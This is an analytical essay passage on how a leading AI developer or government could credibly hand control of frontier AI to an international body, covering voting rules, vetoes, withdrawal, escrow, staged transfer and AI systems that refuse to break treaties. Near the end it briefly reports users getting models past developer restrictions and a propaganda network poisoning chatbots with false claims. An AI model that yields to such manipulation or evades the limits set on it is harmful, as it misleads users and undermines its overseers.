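Unlike Powell's ruling faction, the managers of a private company do not have the final say. Their government can threaten to remove them, which makes refusal less attractive. In the example, managers with an even chance of staying in charge after a handoff refused because they had a 90% chance of staying if they held out. If the government could reduce their chance of staying after a refusal to about 72%, a deal would become possible.

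The threat may also make the managers trust the government less. If it lowers their estimate of their chance of keeping their positions after the handoff from 50% to 35%, the government would have to reduce their chance of surviving a refusal to about 52%. The 2026 dispute may have had both effects on other AI companies, by showing that refusal harms a company and that the government can quickly turn against a supplier.

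A government can seize weights and data centers, but it can't force researchers to stay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back as chief executive within five days. If staff are loyal to the managers, a government gains much less from forcing a handoff.

Staff can also push for a transfer. They may support a handoff to a body they trust and resist one to the military. In 1945 and 1946, Manhattan Project scientists campaigned to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. General Groves favored a bill that gave the armed forces a larger role, but the scientists' side largely won, and the army handed the program over on January 1, 1947. In 2026, many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal, as Kahn reported, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court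 brief on Anthropic's side.

Some managers might be glad to share the responsibility. Altman said in February 2026 that he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI" were a government project, though he did not think this likely. He also said he was terrified of AI companies acting as if they had more power than the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's apparent belief that it should restrain the government when their aims conflict. Altman risked little by saying this, since nobody was offering to take over OpenAI. But a government could more easily approach an executive who had said this in public than one who had argued the opposite.

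### Buy-outs, immunity and guaranteed jobs

Immediate payment is the most credible form of compensation because the managers don't have to trust anyone afterwards, but it could be very expensive. Buying Anthropic alone at its first-day value would cost about a quarter of what the US government spends in a year. In Powell's model, managers who were certain to lose their positions would accept the deal only if whoever was not in charge received at least 42% of the leader's share. A smaller sum might be enough in practice, since an extra billion dollars means little to someone who already has several. For the same reason, there may be no sum that would persuade a founder who mainly wants influence. Buy-outs should therefore work better for investors and ordinary staff.

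Immunity would address the fear of prosecution and lawsuits. A US president can pardon people for past federal crimes, and a later president can't revoke the pardon, so it is more durable than most of the amnesties described earlier. A pardon doesn't cover state crimes, private lawsuits or prosecution abroad. Congress can protect companies from some lawsuits, as it did in 2008 for telephone companies that had helped the government with surveillance. But executives who expect immunity in a future handoff have less reason to be careful now.

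A guaranteed job would let managers keep some influence after a handoff, and the receiving body may need their expertise anyway. But whoever controls access to secret work can make the guarantee worthless. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and remained a senior government adviser after the war. He opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954, one day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, partly because of his past Communist associations.

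## Can votes, vetoes and exit rights protect the former leader?

A state that gives up control will want a say in what the receiving body does next. The usual tools are votes, vetoes, a right to leave and limits on changing the charter. MacAskill combines several of them in "Intelsat for AGI", a plan Forethought published in January 2026 with a plain-English draft treaty. The original Intelsat was an international organization that built the first global satellite communications network in the 1960s. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to check.

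Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's core idea as giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. The nine founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the body's approval to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations, and would have to let inspectors confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research. One or more companies would develop AGI under contract. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

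### Who would win the votes?

Votes are allocated according to equity. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is for countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither attacked members nor trained frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could decide these alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the goals it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. The United States could block any of these, but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The other eight founders together could provide just enough, bringing the total to 67%. If even one of them refused, the United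 States would need support from later members.

| Rule, if all equity carries votes | What the United States needs to pass a decision | Who else can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | No outside support | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of votes | 14.7 of the other 48 points | Countries with more than 33.3 points |
| Two-thirds of votes and of founders | The same, including five other founders | The same, or any four founders |
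| 85% of votes | 33 of the other 48 points | Countries with more than 15 points |
| Unanimity | Every other member | Any member |

However, some of the equity may carry no votes. Companies that buy shares receive profits but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. It would have the same share at the start, before anyone buys any of the 23%. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries in good standing that stay outside may have no votes either. In that case, the United States could pass major decisions alone until other countries had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

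MacAskill's outline of the plan requires two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The treaty text lacks this safeguard. Without it, the other founders might be unable to stop the United States from changing the AI's goals.

Forethought also favors fixing each country's voting power in advance. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, for instance by creating digital citizens, and could then take over a body that gave each person one vote. Fixed votes would protect a former leader from this, although they could become very unfair if populations changed a lot.

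With 52% of the votes, the United States could not lose a vote on anything. But it would get this protection mainly by giving up very little control. A company that had been the leader would be much worse off, because it would have no votes and the members could give the development contract to a competitor.

### Different rules for different decisions

The votes that protect the United States would leave its allies with little protection. Enforcement needs a two-thirds vote, so the United States could block any attempt to punish it for breaking the treaty. The training limit is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States might also be able to change it alone. The allies would have agreed not to train frontier models, with little assurance that the United States would follow the same rules.

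In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes argue that it is hard to design a voting system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. A higher voting threshold makes it harder to exploit a minority but slows decisions.

Many organizations use different voting thresholds for different issues, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The International Monetary Fund requires 70% of votes for investment decisions and 85% for amendments, and only the United States has enough votes to block an amendment alone. In ITER, a fusion energy project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, the European Union has about 45% of the votes. But the budget, new members and amendments require unanimity, so the European Union cannot impose them.

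An AI body could do something similar. It could need the former leader's consent to reduce the leader's revenue or access to the models, and the approval of six of the nine founders to change whose orders the AI obeys. A simple majority could settle budgets and hiring. Each side could then block the decisions where it had the most to lose, but not ordinary work.

Members would still argue about which rule applied. The United States might call the release of a model a routine test, for example, and MacAskill's draft has no procedure for settling such disputes. The great powers saw the same problem when they created the United Nations in 1945, and insisted that their veto also cover disputes over whether a question was procedural and therefore exempt from the veto.

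### What does a veto protect?

A veto keeps the default in place, so its protection depends on what happens when no decision passes. Suppose the former leader should receive 40% of the body's revenue. If the payments continue until two-thirds of the votes change them, a leader with more than a third of the votes can block any change. But if two-thirds must approve the payments every year, other countries with more than a third of the votes can stop them. Under MacAskill's draft, those countries could also keep a finished model off the market, which would deny the United States the revenue it expected from that model.

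*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a different default, in which a state that rejects new rules for AI chips can fall back on a basic set of permitted uses. But according to the paper, major states would probably refuse if this shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

The original Intelsat limited how long a minority could block a decision. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percentage points from other members. If members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The European members could delay these decisions but not block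 them forever. A similar rule in MacAskill's body, lowering the threshold from two-thirds to 60% after 60 days, would reduce the outside support the United States needed from 14.7 points to 8.

The strongest vetoes also let their holders block attempts to remove them. *UN Executive Council beyond an Outdated Paradigm* points out that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so each can protect its own veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that the great powers' veto was close to inevitable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), American and Russian vetoes have kept the Council from responding effectively to major crises, and the veto also makes reform nearly impossible.

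The Republic of China lost this veto without any amendment to the UN Charter, which still names it as a permanent member. Its government moved to Taiwan in 1949 but held China's permanent seat until October 1971. The General Assembly, where no country has a veto, then voted 76 to 35 to recognize the People's Republic as China's representative. An AI leader could lose a veto in a similar way, through a dispute about who represents it.

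The Security Council veto also reflects military power that its holders kept, which is why delegates in 1946 doubted that a ban on vetoes would matter much. In an AI handoff, the former leader would have just given away the power behind its veto, so it would need some other way to stop the body's managers if they ignored the veto.

Under MacAskill's plan, having the data centers on American soil might protect the United States. The other founders could not move them by amending the treaty without American consent. But he also wants every founder to have access to kill switches, so that the United States could not seize the data centers and continue alone. He suspects the United States would refuse this, and suggests each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. The United States could then damage the project by leaving, but might not be able to run a competitive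 project alone.

The plan also puts a time limit on its protections for the United States. Members must agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft contains no voting rule for that negotiation and no provision for its failure. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative, but if they expired, it could lose both its majority and its veto.

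The United States accepted a similar deadline for Intelsat, partly because it expected its technological advantage to shrink anyway. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40%. In the body MacAskill proposes, a 40% share would still be enough to block major decisions but no longer enough to win ordinary ones. Intelsat's temporary agreement also required the permanent one to protect members' investments, a condition that MacAskill's draft lacks.

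### Can a former leader leave and take its assets back?

MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, and the body owns the models it develops. When a treaty does not cover withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave if all the other parties agree (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Without their agreement, a state can leave if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. An unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks these might be met if an outside country had a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI.

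A withdrawal clause would make the former leader's position clearer but would not end every dispute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has one, yet the UN does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. A legal right to leave may therefore matter little compared with having the means to act alone.

For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because that is about the fastest a frontier data center has been built so far. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose 12 months and require certification that the departing state will be unable to build dangerous AI. This rule protects the countries that stay, but it means a former leader could not leave in order to restart its program. Even without the certification,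 an American project that could do no frontier work during a year's notice might come out of it behind, since Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

Under MacAskill's proposal, non-members that train models above the limit without permission lose their good standing and their access to AI-related trade. As a member, the United States could block such a finding against itself, but it would lose those votes if it left. The other countries would then have at most 48 points, and 32 would be enough to cut it off from this trade. Those countries include the Netherlands and Japan, which make equipment needed for advanced chips.

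A right to leave is worth only what the departing state can achieve on its own. In the earlier example, a contest was worth 0.56 to the leader, so the body would have to offer at least that much to keep the leader in. If the leader's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.2 over the next five years, leaving would then be worth only 0.16, even under the same withdrawal clause.

An exit right would protect the former leader only if it could leave with a copy of the latest models, which other members had helped to pay for, because its original ones would be outdated. Model weights cannot be divided according to investment as chips can, since each copy is a complete model. If every founder could take a copy when it left, each departure would create another rival and weaken the body's monopoly on AGI.

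Repaying the departing member's money would avoid this, but the body might refuse. Britain contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, before it left the EU. It did not get the money back, and it lost access to the encrypted service for governments. The World Bank gives members some protection from the majority by requiring every member to accept any change to the right to withdraw. But a unanimity rule does not help a departing member recover its assets if no one can force the body to return them.

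### What if companies keep control?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AI development to companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Governments would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a dangerous AI model. Bostrom thought the AI industry in 2025 already came fairly close to this arrangement.

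Under this model, a company would not have to hand over control, but it would depend on the host government's promise not to seize the company later. Bostrom suggests several ways to make this promise more credible. The company could put some of its data centers and intellectual property abroad, and treaties could protect foreign investors. A group of countries could receive keys that let them jointly shut down the data centers if the government seized the company. Wealthy and politically influential shareholders would have their own reasons to oppose a takeover.

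Foreign shareholders might still have little control. Bostrom imagines classes of shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and suggests that a single country might own up to 20% of a company. In an invented example, a company sells a billion shares with one vote each and gives its founders a million shares with 1,000 votes each. The founders own 0.1% of the company but have half the votes, while a country that buys 20% of the one-vote shares has only 10% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely.

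In a LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom argued that his model gives both the company and its government a veto over new AI, while a government-run project would have only one veto. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a company protected against seizure may still be unable to keep its own rules, because the government could use regulation or contracts to get what it wanted.

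MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that private control would last. They expect a government to step in if a company comes close to AGI, perhaps in a hurry and without involving its allies. They also point out that corporate boards were not designed to govern political power. Bostrom presents his model mainly as a way to manage the period before full superintelligence, so it may not protect anyone after superintelligence arrives, which is the point that worries them most.

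*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* notes that the Chinese government restricts foreign investment and has a lot of control over companies, which would make the model hard to copy there. Others doubt that the American government could make the necessary promises. One commenter on LessWrong argued that President Trump had made every American guarantee worthless. Bostrom replied that investors still buy American government bonds, which suggests that they trust the country's financial promises and property law more than its other commitments.

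Demand for bonds is only limited evidence about AI, though, because a government repays its lenders partly so that it can borrow again. It would lose that reason if AI made it rich enough not to need loans.

### Would China accept either plan?

MacAskill would invite China to join the body he proposes, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. If China bought the entire 23% on sale, it would have about 24% of the votes, including its share of the equity for countries in good standing. That would not be enough to block a major decision, which takes more than 33.3%. China would also need the body's permission to train frontier models.

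If China stayed outside but stopped frontier training, it would receive some of the profits, limited access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But it would give up its best means of enforcing that promise. The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat and launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small, but the Soviet Union had little need for a global network because most of its long-distance communication was domestic. China has much stronger reasons to keep its own AI program.

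Bostrom does not expect his model to end Chinese AI development either. He thinks rivals might continue even if they owned large stakes in American companies and trusted the United States to respect their ownership, because the United States could still refuse to sell them its best AI. Owning shares might make their programs somewhat smaller or less urgent. He also accepts that China might be more willing to close its projects in favor of a joint organization than in favor of an American company. One reason is that the United States would tax the company's profits before foreign shareholders received their part.

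Scher and colleagues give China a much stronger position. In their plan, the United States and China are the first members of the council in charge, and each has a veto. But the council would stop the development of superintelligence instead of building it, and would ban new training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. A veto should be easier to enforce in this council because it would not have a stronger AI than its members have. The United States would still have to give up its technological lead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

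## Can transfer in stages or assets held in escrow make the promises credible?

A homeowner who pays a builder in stages loses at most one payment if the builder disappears. A leader could hand over control of AI in stages too, so that the receiving body never gains much at once by breaking its promises. Either side could also put something valuable in escrow, leaving it with a third party that returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Unlike votes and vetoes, these arrangements might still work if the receiving body ignored its own charter.

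### How smaller steps help

Powell's condition compares the gain from agreement with the shift in power in a single period, so the size of each step matters. If a contest would destroy 20% of the value, very patient actors can tolerate a shift of up to 0.25 in the chance of winning per period. Suppose a handoff would lower the leader's chance from 0.7 to 0.1. Losing 0.6 in one step would exceed the limit and prevent a deal, but three steps of 0.2 would each stay below it.

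| | Leader's chance of winning | Leader: value of a contest, per year | Leader: most it could keep if the transfer stopped here, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the handoff | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| After stage 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After stage 2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| After stage 3 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

At every stage, the leader can do slightly better by taking the next step than by starting a contest. Before stage 1, for example, a contest is worth 0.56 to the leader, while the next step leaves it with up to 0.60.

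However, a very patient leader should refuse the first step, because it can get 0.56 a year from a contest now and at most 0.28 once the transfer is complete (last row). Passing Powell's test at every step is therefore not enough. Krainin (2015) shows that fairly slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. In this example, a very patient leader should give up no more than 0.25 in total, however many steps the transfer takes.

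Stages are more useful if the leader cares a lot about the next few years. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a contest is worth 5.6 to the leader. If the leader keeps all the benefits from AI until the last stage takes effect, a single transfer after one year would be worth at most 3.52 to it, and three annual stages at most 4.75. Placing the three stages at the end of years 1, 3 and 5 would raise the maximum to 5.75, which is more than the contest is worth, so the leader could accept.

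One large transfer at the end of year 5 would also be worth 5.75 if the leader carried it out, but laggards would have no reason to believe it would. At that point the leader would still have a 0.7 chance of winning, and it would choose a contest worth 5.6 over a transfer worth 3.52. With stages, its chance would have fallen to 0.3 by then and a contest would be worth only 2.4, so it would complete the transfer. Stages can make the leader's promise to finish more believable because they steadily reduce what it could gain from fighting.

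These figures are generous to the leader. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) calculates the size of each concession in the gradual bargaining model described earlier. If the chance of winning equals the share of resources held, each concession equals the opponent's cost of fighting multiplied by (1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>. For a leader whose cost of fighting equals two years of benefits, each concession is 2 percentage points a year. Moving 60 points would take 30 years, which is far too slow for AI.

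### Can AI control be divided?

Chips are easy to hand over in portions, but model weights are not. If a leader split the weights file into ten parts and transferred one each year, the first nine would be useless until the tenth arrived, so most of the power would still move at once.

Fearon's paper shows that if the disputed resource comes only in fixed units, a sufficiently patient state may fight rather than give up even one, however small. The state would benefit from any compensation for only one round but would have less power in every later round.

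A leader could try to split the transfer into smaller steps by handing over older models first. The receiving body might get a year-old model, then a six-month-old one, and finally the newest. But the best open-weight models are less than a year behind on most measures, so the first stage would give the body little that it could not download. The leader could also let the body use the newest model on the leader's own servers before handing over the weights. This would give the body's staff useful experience, but the leader could still end their access.

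Rapid AI progress makes the stages hard to plan. Negotiators can specify how many chips will change hands in a given year, but not how much power those chips will give their holder by then. Suppose the second stage is designed to lower the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3, but a new training method makes the same chips more decisive, so the leader's chance would fall to 0.15 instead. The loss would then be 0.35, above the limit of 0.25, and the leader would have reason to stop. A schedule tied to capability tests could adjust for this, although each side would have a stake in the results.

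Fearon also argues that where a series of concessions ends depends on how strongly additional resources affect the odds of winning. If the effect is small, the two sides tend to settle at a fairly even division, but if it is large, the side that starts ahead eventually gets nearly everything. The second case seems plausible for AI if whoever has the most chips can also automate research fastest. A leader would then have a strong reason to stop conceding just before the halfway point, since it would find each later demand harder to refuse. If extra chips bring diminishing returns, a staged handoff might end in shared control.

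### Stopping partway and the last step

In the five-year example, the leader receives its reward early and may be tempted to stop before finishing the transfer. At the start of year 3, it has completed one stage, and each side has an even chance of winning a contest. Finishing the transfer is worth 4.75 years of benefits to the leader. The receiving body could expect only 4.0 from a contest, so it might accept that much and let the leader keep 6.0. Laggards that foresee this will want a penalty for stopping that at least cancels the leader's gain of 1.25 years of benefits.

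A 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea broke down partway in this manner. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. Inspectors had to account for its nuclear material before it received the key reactor parts, and it would dismantle its old plants only as the new ones were finished. In late 2002, after accusing North Korea of a secret uranium program, the United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its old reactor, which it still had because the agreement never reached the later stages. Each side lost less than it would have if it had delivered everything first, but the arrangement also left North Korea able to build a bomb, and it tested one in 2006.

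The last stage is the most difficult, because afterwards the receiving body has nothing more to gain from treating the leader well. During the earlier stages, the body may treat the leader well so that the next stage goes ahead. But a leader that expects mistreatment after the last of three stages will refuse to take it. The second stage then becomes the last, so the body has no reason to behave well after it either, and the same reasoning can undo the whole schedule.

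The leader could avoid this by permanently keeping something the body needs, such as a tenth of the chips or control over part of their supply. But then the handoff is incomplete, and laggards may object that the leader is keeping the means to start again. The leader could also make the last step very small, but the weights make this hard.

Stages can also help the leader judge whether the receiving body is honest. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 70% chance that it is, and that a dishonest body would be equally likely to cheat or behave well at each stage. If the body behaves well twice, the leader can raise its estimate to 90%. But if a dishonest body would behave well until it had everything, the estimate should stay at 70%. The leader therefore learns most when a dishonest body would be too impatient or disorganized to wait.

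### Escrow and hostages

Rulers once sent their children to live at a rival's court as hostages, so breaking a treaty would put the children in danger. A deposit of money or equipment can serve the same purpose without endangering anyone. In the five-year example, the leader does better to finish the transfer if stopping would mean losing a deposit worth more than 1.25.

The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea of hostages to business contracts in the 1980s. A good hostage is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it, because otherwise the holder may be tempted to invent a violation as an excuse to keep it. Cash is therefore a poor hostage unless a neutral party holds it. A specialized factory or an encrypted file that the holder cannot use would be better.

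The escrow holder also has to be willing to impose the penalty. After a violation, it may prefer to forgive a powerful country rather than make an enemy of it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling discusses a similar difficulty with threats that would hurt the person who carries them out. One remedy is to delegate the threat to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying it out, and who bears none of the other harmful consequences. Schelling also mentions time locks on bank vaults, which protect the staff because they can't open the door early even if threatened. An escrow holder could likewise be safer if it could not return the deposit before an agreed date.

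Hostile governments have used escrow before. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. Both sides could complete this exchange within hours. A longer-term part of the settlement worked less well. Another $1 billion went into an account to pay Americans' legal claims, and Iran promised to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million, but from late 1992 Iran let the balance stay below that level.

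A deposit may also fail to deter a party from breaking its promise. Russia kept about $300 billion of its central bank reserves within reach of Western governments, but the risk of losing the money did not stop it from invading Ukraine in 2022. Those governments froze the reserves after the invasion.

### Chips in a country the leader does not control

Patell and Guest suggest using computing power as a deposit. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run its models. If it broke its promise of restraint, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest classify this idea as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to it today.

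Patell and Guest also consider when the owner should get its deposit back. If the United States deposited money for ten years, it could wait to get the money back and attack in year 11. Chips could stay abroad indefinitely because their owner could use them the whole time. For other assets, Patell and Guest suggest returning the deposit a long time after AI reaches an agreed level of capability. This would protect rivals for a limited period, giving them time to negotiate a new international order or catch up in AI.

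The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because it must be small enough for the owner's government to approve but large enough to deter the owner from breaking its promise. The power shift problem applies here too, since the deposit may seem trivial once AI has made the owner much richer. Patell and Guest propose increasing the deposit as the American economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. A president seems unlikely to give up world dominance to recover the original Declaration of Independence, but a collection of such objects might add something to a larger deposit.

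Chips have an advantage here, because they should become more valuable as AI does. But they become outdated within a few years, so the owner would have to keep sending new ones. An agreement could require a fixed share of the owner's total computing power to remain abroad, provided someone could count the chips at home.

Even a large share of chips held abroad might be too small. Suppose the leader's benefits are proportional to its chips, and it would need two years to replace any that the host destroyed. If it lost 30% of its chips, it would lose 0.57 years of benefits, less than half of the 1.25 years needed to keep it from stopping partway in the earlier example. To reach 1.25, it would have to keep about two-thirds of its chips abroad. Even keeping all of them there might not deter a leader that expected to dominate the world.

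A dominant leader might also take the deposit back by force. Patell and Guest point out that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on anyone else, so the leader would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. Spreading the chips among several hosts would make this harder. If there were five sites and the leader had an independent 90% chance of capturing each one intact, it would have a 59% chance of capturing all five. But if the same software controlled every site, one flaw in it might let the leader disable them all.

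The arrangement would also create new risks for the leader. To run a model on chips abroad, it would have to send the weights there, at least in encrypted form, and the host might try to steal them. The host could also threaten to destroy the chips over an unrelated trade dispute. A leader would probably want a host that depended on its goodwill, while laggards would want a host independent of the leader.

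Somebody would also have to decide whether the leader had broken its promise. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä considers a future in which competing AI systems jointly build a more capable arbitrator to check one another's commitments. This lets each system be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased the arbitrator. But the arbitrator would have to keep growing to remain more capable than the systems it judges, and it might take more resources than the agreements are worth.

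### What could protect the former leader?

Patell and Guest want to reassure laggards about a leader that keeps its AI. A leader that gives up control needs reassurance itself, in the form of a deposit from the receiving body or its members. Patell and Guest do not discuss this case, so what follows applies the theory to it.

Escrow is much more realistic for a partial handoff than for a complete one, because a complete handoff requires a much larger deposit. Suppose the receiving body promises the former leader 0.56 a year. After stage 3, a contest would be worth only 0.08 to the leader, so the body could cut the payment to that level without provoking one. It would save 0.48 a year, which is worth 4.8 in total. The body would keep its promise only if it stood to lose a deposit worth at least that much, nearly half the value of frontier AI. If the transfer stopped after stage 1, a contest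 would still be worth 0.40 to the leader, and a deposit of 1.6 would be enough.

Member governments could put money in escrow. China, for example, has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves and keeps a large part of them in dollars, which the United States could freeze. Those dollar reserves already act as a kind of collateral, but they would matter less to each side if AI made both countries much richer, and China could move them elsewhere before breaking the agreement.

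The receiving body could also keep a fixed share of its chips in the former leader's territory, the reverse of Patell and Guest's proposal. The body would use them remotely, and the former leader could shut them down if its payments stopped. The agreement would have to cover each new generation of chips, or the body could gradually move its important work to data centers elsewhere.

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes ask the supplier to leave the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to them if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The receiving body could similarly deposit an encrypted copy of its newest model every few months, and the agent would release it to the former leader if the body broke the agreement. The body would lose little by doing this as long as it kept its word, and the deposit, unlike money, would stay important as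 AI improved.

If the copy raised the former leader's chance of winning a contest from 0.1 to 0.5, the body would have to pay it at least 0.40 a year, instead of 0.08, to avoid one. The former leader would need enough chips to run the model and a way to check that the body had not deposited a weaker one. The agent would hold one of the most valuable files in the world, so it would need security as good as the body's own. The other members may object that a released model could restart the race that the handoff was meant to end. They could reduce that danger by keeping their promises, but a false accusation or a mistake by the agent could still lead to the model's release.

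## Can AI systems, hardware or outside powers enforce the bargain?

Deposits and penalties make an actor lose something if it breaks a promise, but one that expects to dominate the world may accept the loss. A foreclosure guarantee would take away its ability to break the promise. Patell and Guest discuss such guarantees as reassurance for laggards, but the guarantees could also protect a former leader from the body to which it handed control.

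A guarantee of this kind would still work if the actor became much richer or changed its intentions, so it would avoid both the power shift and type shift problems. An imperfect guarantee could be enough. In an earlier example, a laggard could tolerate a 10% risk of abuse. If it saw a 50% chance that the leader would want to abuse its advantage, a guarantee with an 80% chance of holding would reduce the risk to that level. A leader might need a more reliable guarantee. Suppose a contest is worth 0.56 a year to the leader, and the receiving body promises it 0.66 but would cut this to 0.08 if the guarantee failed. The leader should accept only if it sees at least an 83% chance that the guarantee will hold.

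| Mechanism | Whom it could protect | What has to work | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty-following AI | Both sides, if both agreed on the treaty | The AI refuses even when its owner tries to get around the rules | Research proposal |
| Chips that enforce limits | Both sides, if neither can change the rules alone | The chips resist tampering by a state that owns them | Designs, perhaps several years from use |
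| Split weights or keys | Anyone whose part is necessary | Nobody can copy the complete weights while the model runs | Mature cryptography, but no known use in a shared frontier project |
| Defense-only weapons | Mainly the weaker side | The weapons can tell a real attack from a fake one | Concept |
| Automatic degradation | The target of a first strike | The trigger detects a strike without false alarms | Concept |

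### AI that refuses to break a treaty

A leader could promise that its AI will lack certain abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons. This is hard because dangerous abilities tend to appear as a model becomes generally more capable, and the developer would have to find and remove them. The leader could instead promise that the AI will refuse to use those abilities, even if its operator asks. As a modest start, Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave.

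*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposed AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may need such agents most. Immunity and the prospect of pardons already make lawsuits and prosecutions a weak check on officials, and the threat of prison does not deter an AI agent. This matters to a leader who has handed over control, because a director of the receiving body who wanted to seize power would normally need the staff's help. Obedient AI could replace the staff, whereas law-following AI would refuse to help with an illegal seizure.

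Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to agreements between states. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, a treaty-following agent would look for treaty provisions that might apply and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal set up for that treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty and refuse if that chance was too high. Maas and Olasunkanmi think this could make a promise to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. For example, if such agents ran a receiving body's accounts, they would refuse an order to stop paying the former leader.

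Reliability is probably a bigger obstacle than legal knowledge. AI-written briefs submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores. But *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the proposal fits badly with the probabilistic nature of AI models, and Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves considered the agents of 2025 too brittle for the job. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its decision, so a treaty partner could read a convincing legal argument and still not know why the agent acted.

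A dishonest party could also tamper with the evidence. Under international law, the meaning of a treaty depends partly on how its members have applied it, so a receiving body could plant records suggesting that everyone had accepted lower payments. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a similar effort by a pro-Russian network, which published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In tests they describe, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. Limiting the agents to authenticated records would help. It would be harder to stop a body from dividing a breach among many agents, each acting legally on its own.

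If an agent breaks the treaty anyway, someone has to answer for it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the central innovation of law-following AI as giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Maas and Olasunkanmi give the agents no duties of their own and want the state that uses them to be responsible. Otherwise a state could blame its software for a breach it had wanted.

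### How far can alignment training bind an owner?

A treaty-following model would have to behave well in situations its trainers never thought of. Current training does not reliably achieve this. Patell and Guest note that users have often got models to do things the developers had tried to prevent. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that developers still did not know how to make AI systems that reliably act as their users intend, a simpler goal than following a treaty against a user's wishes.

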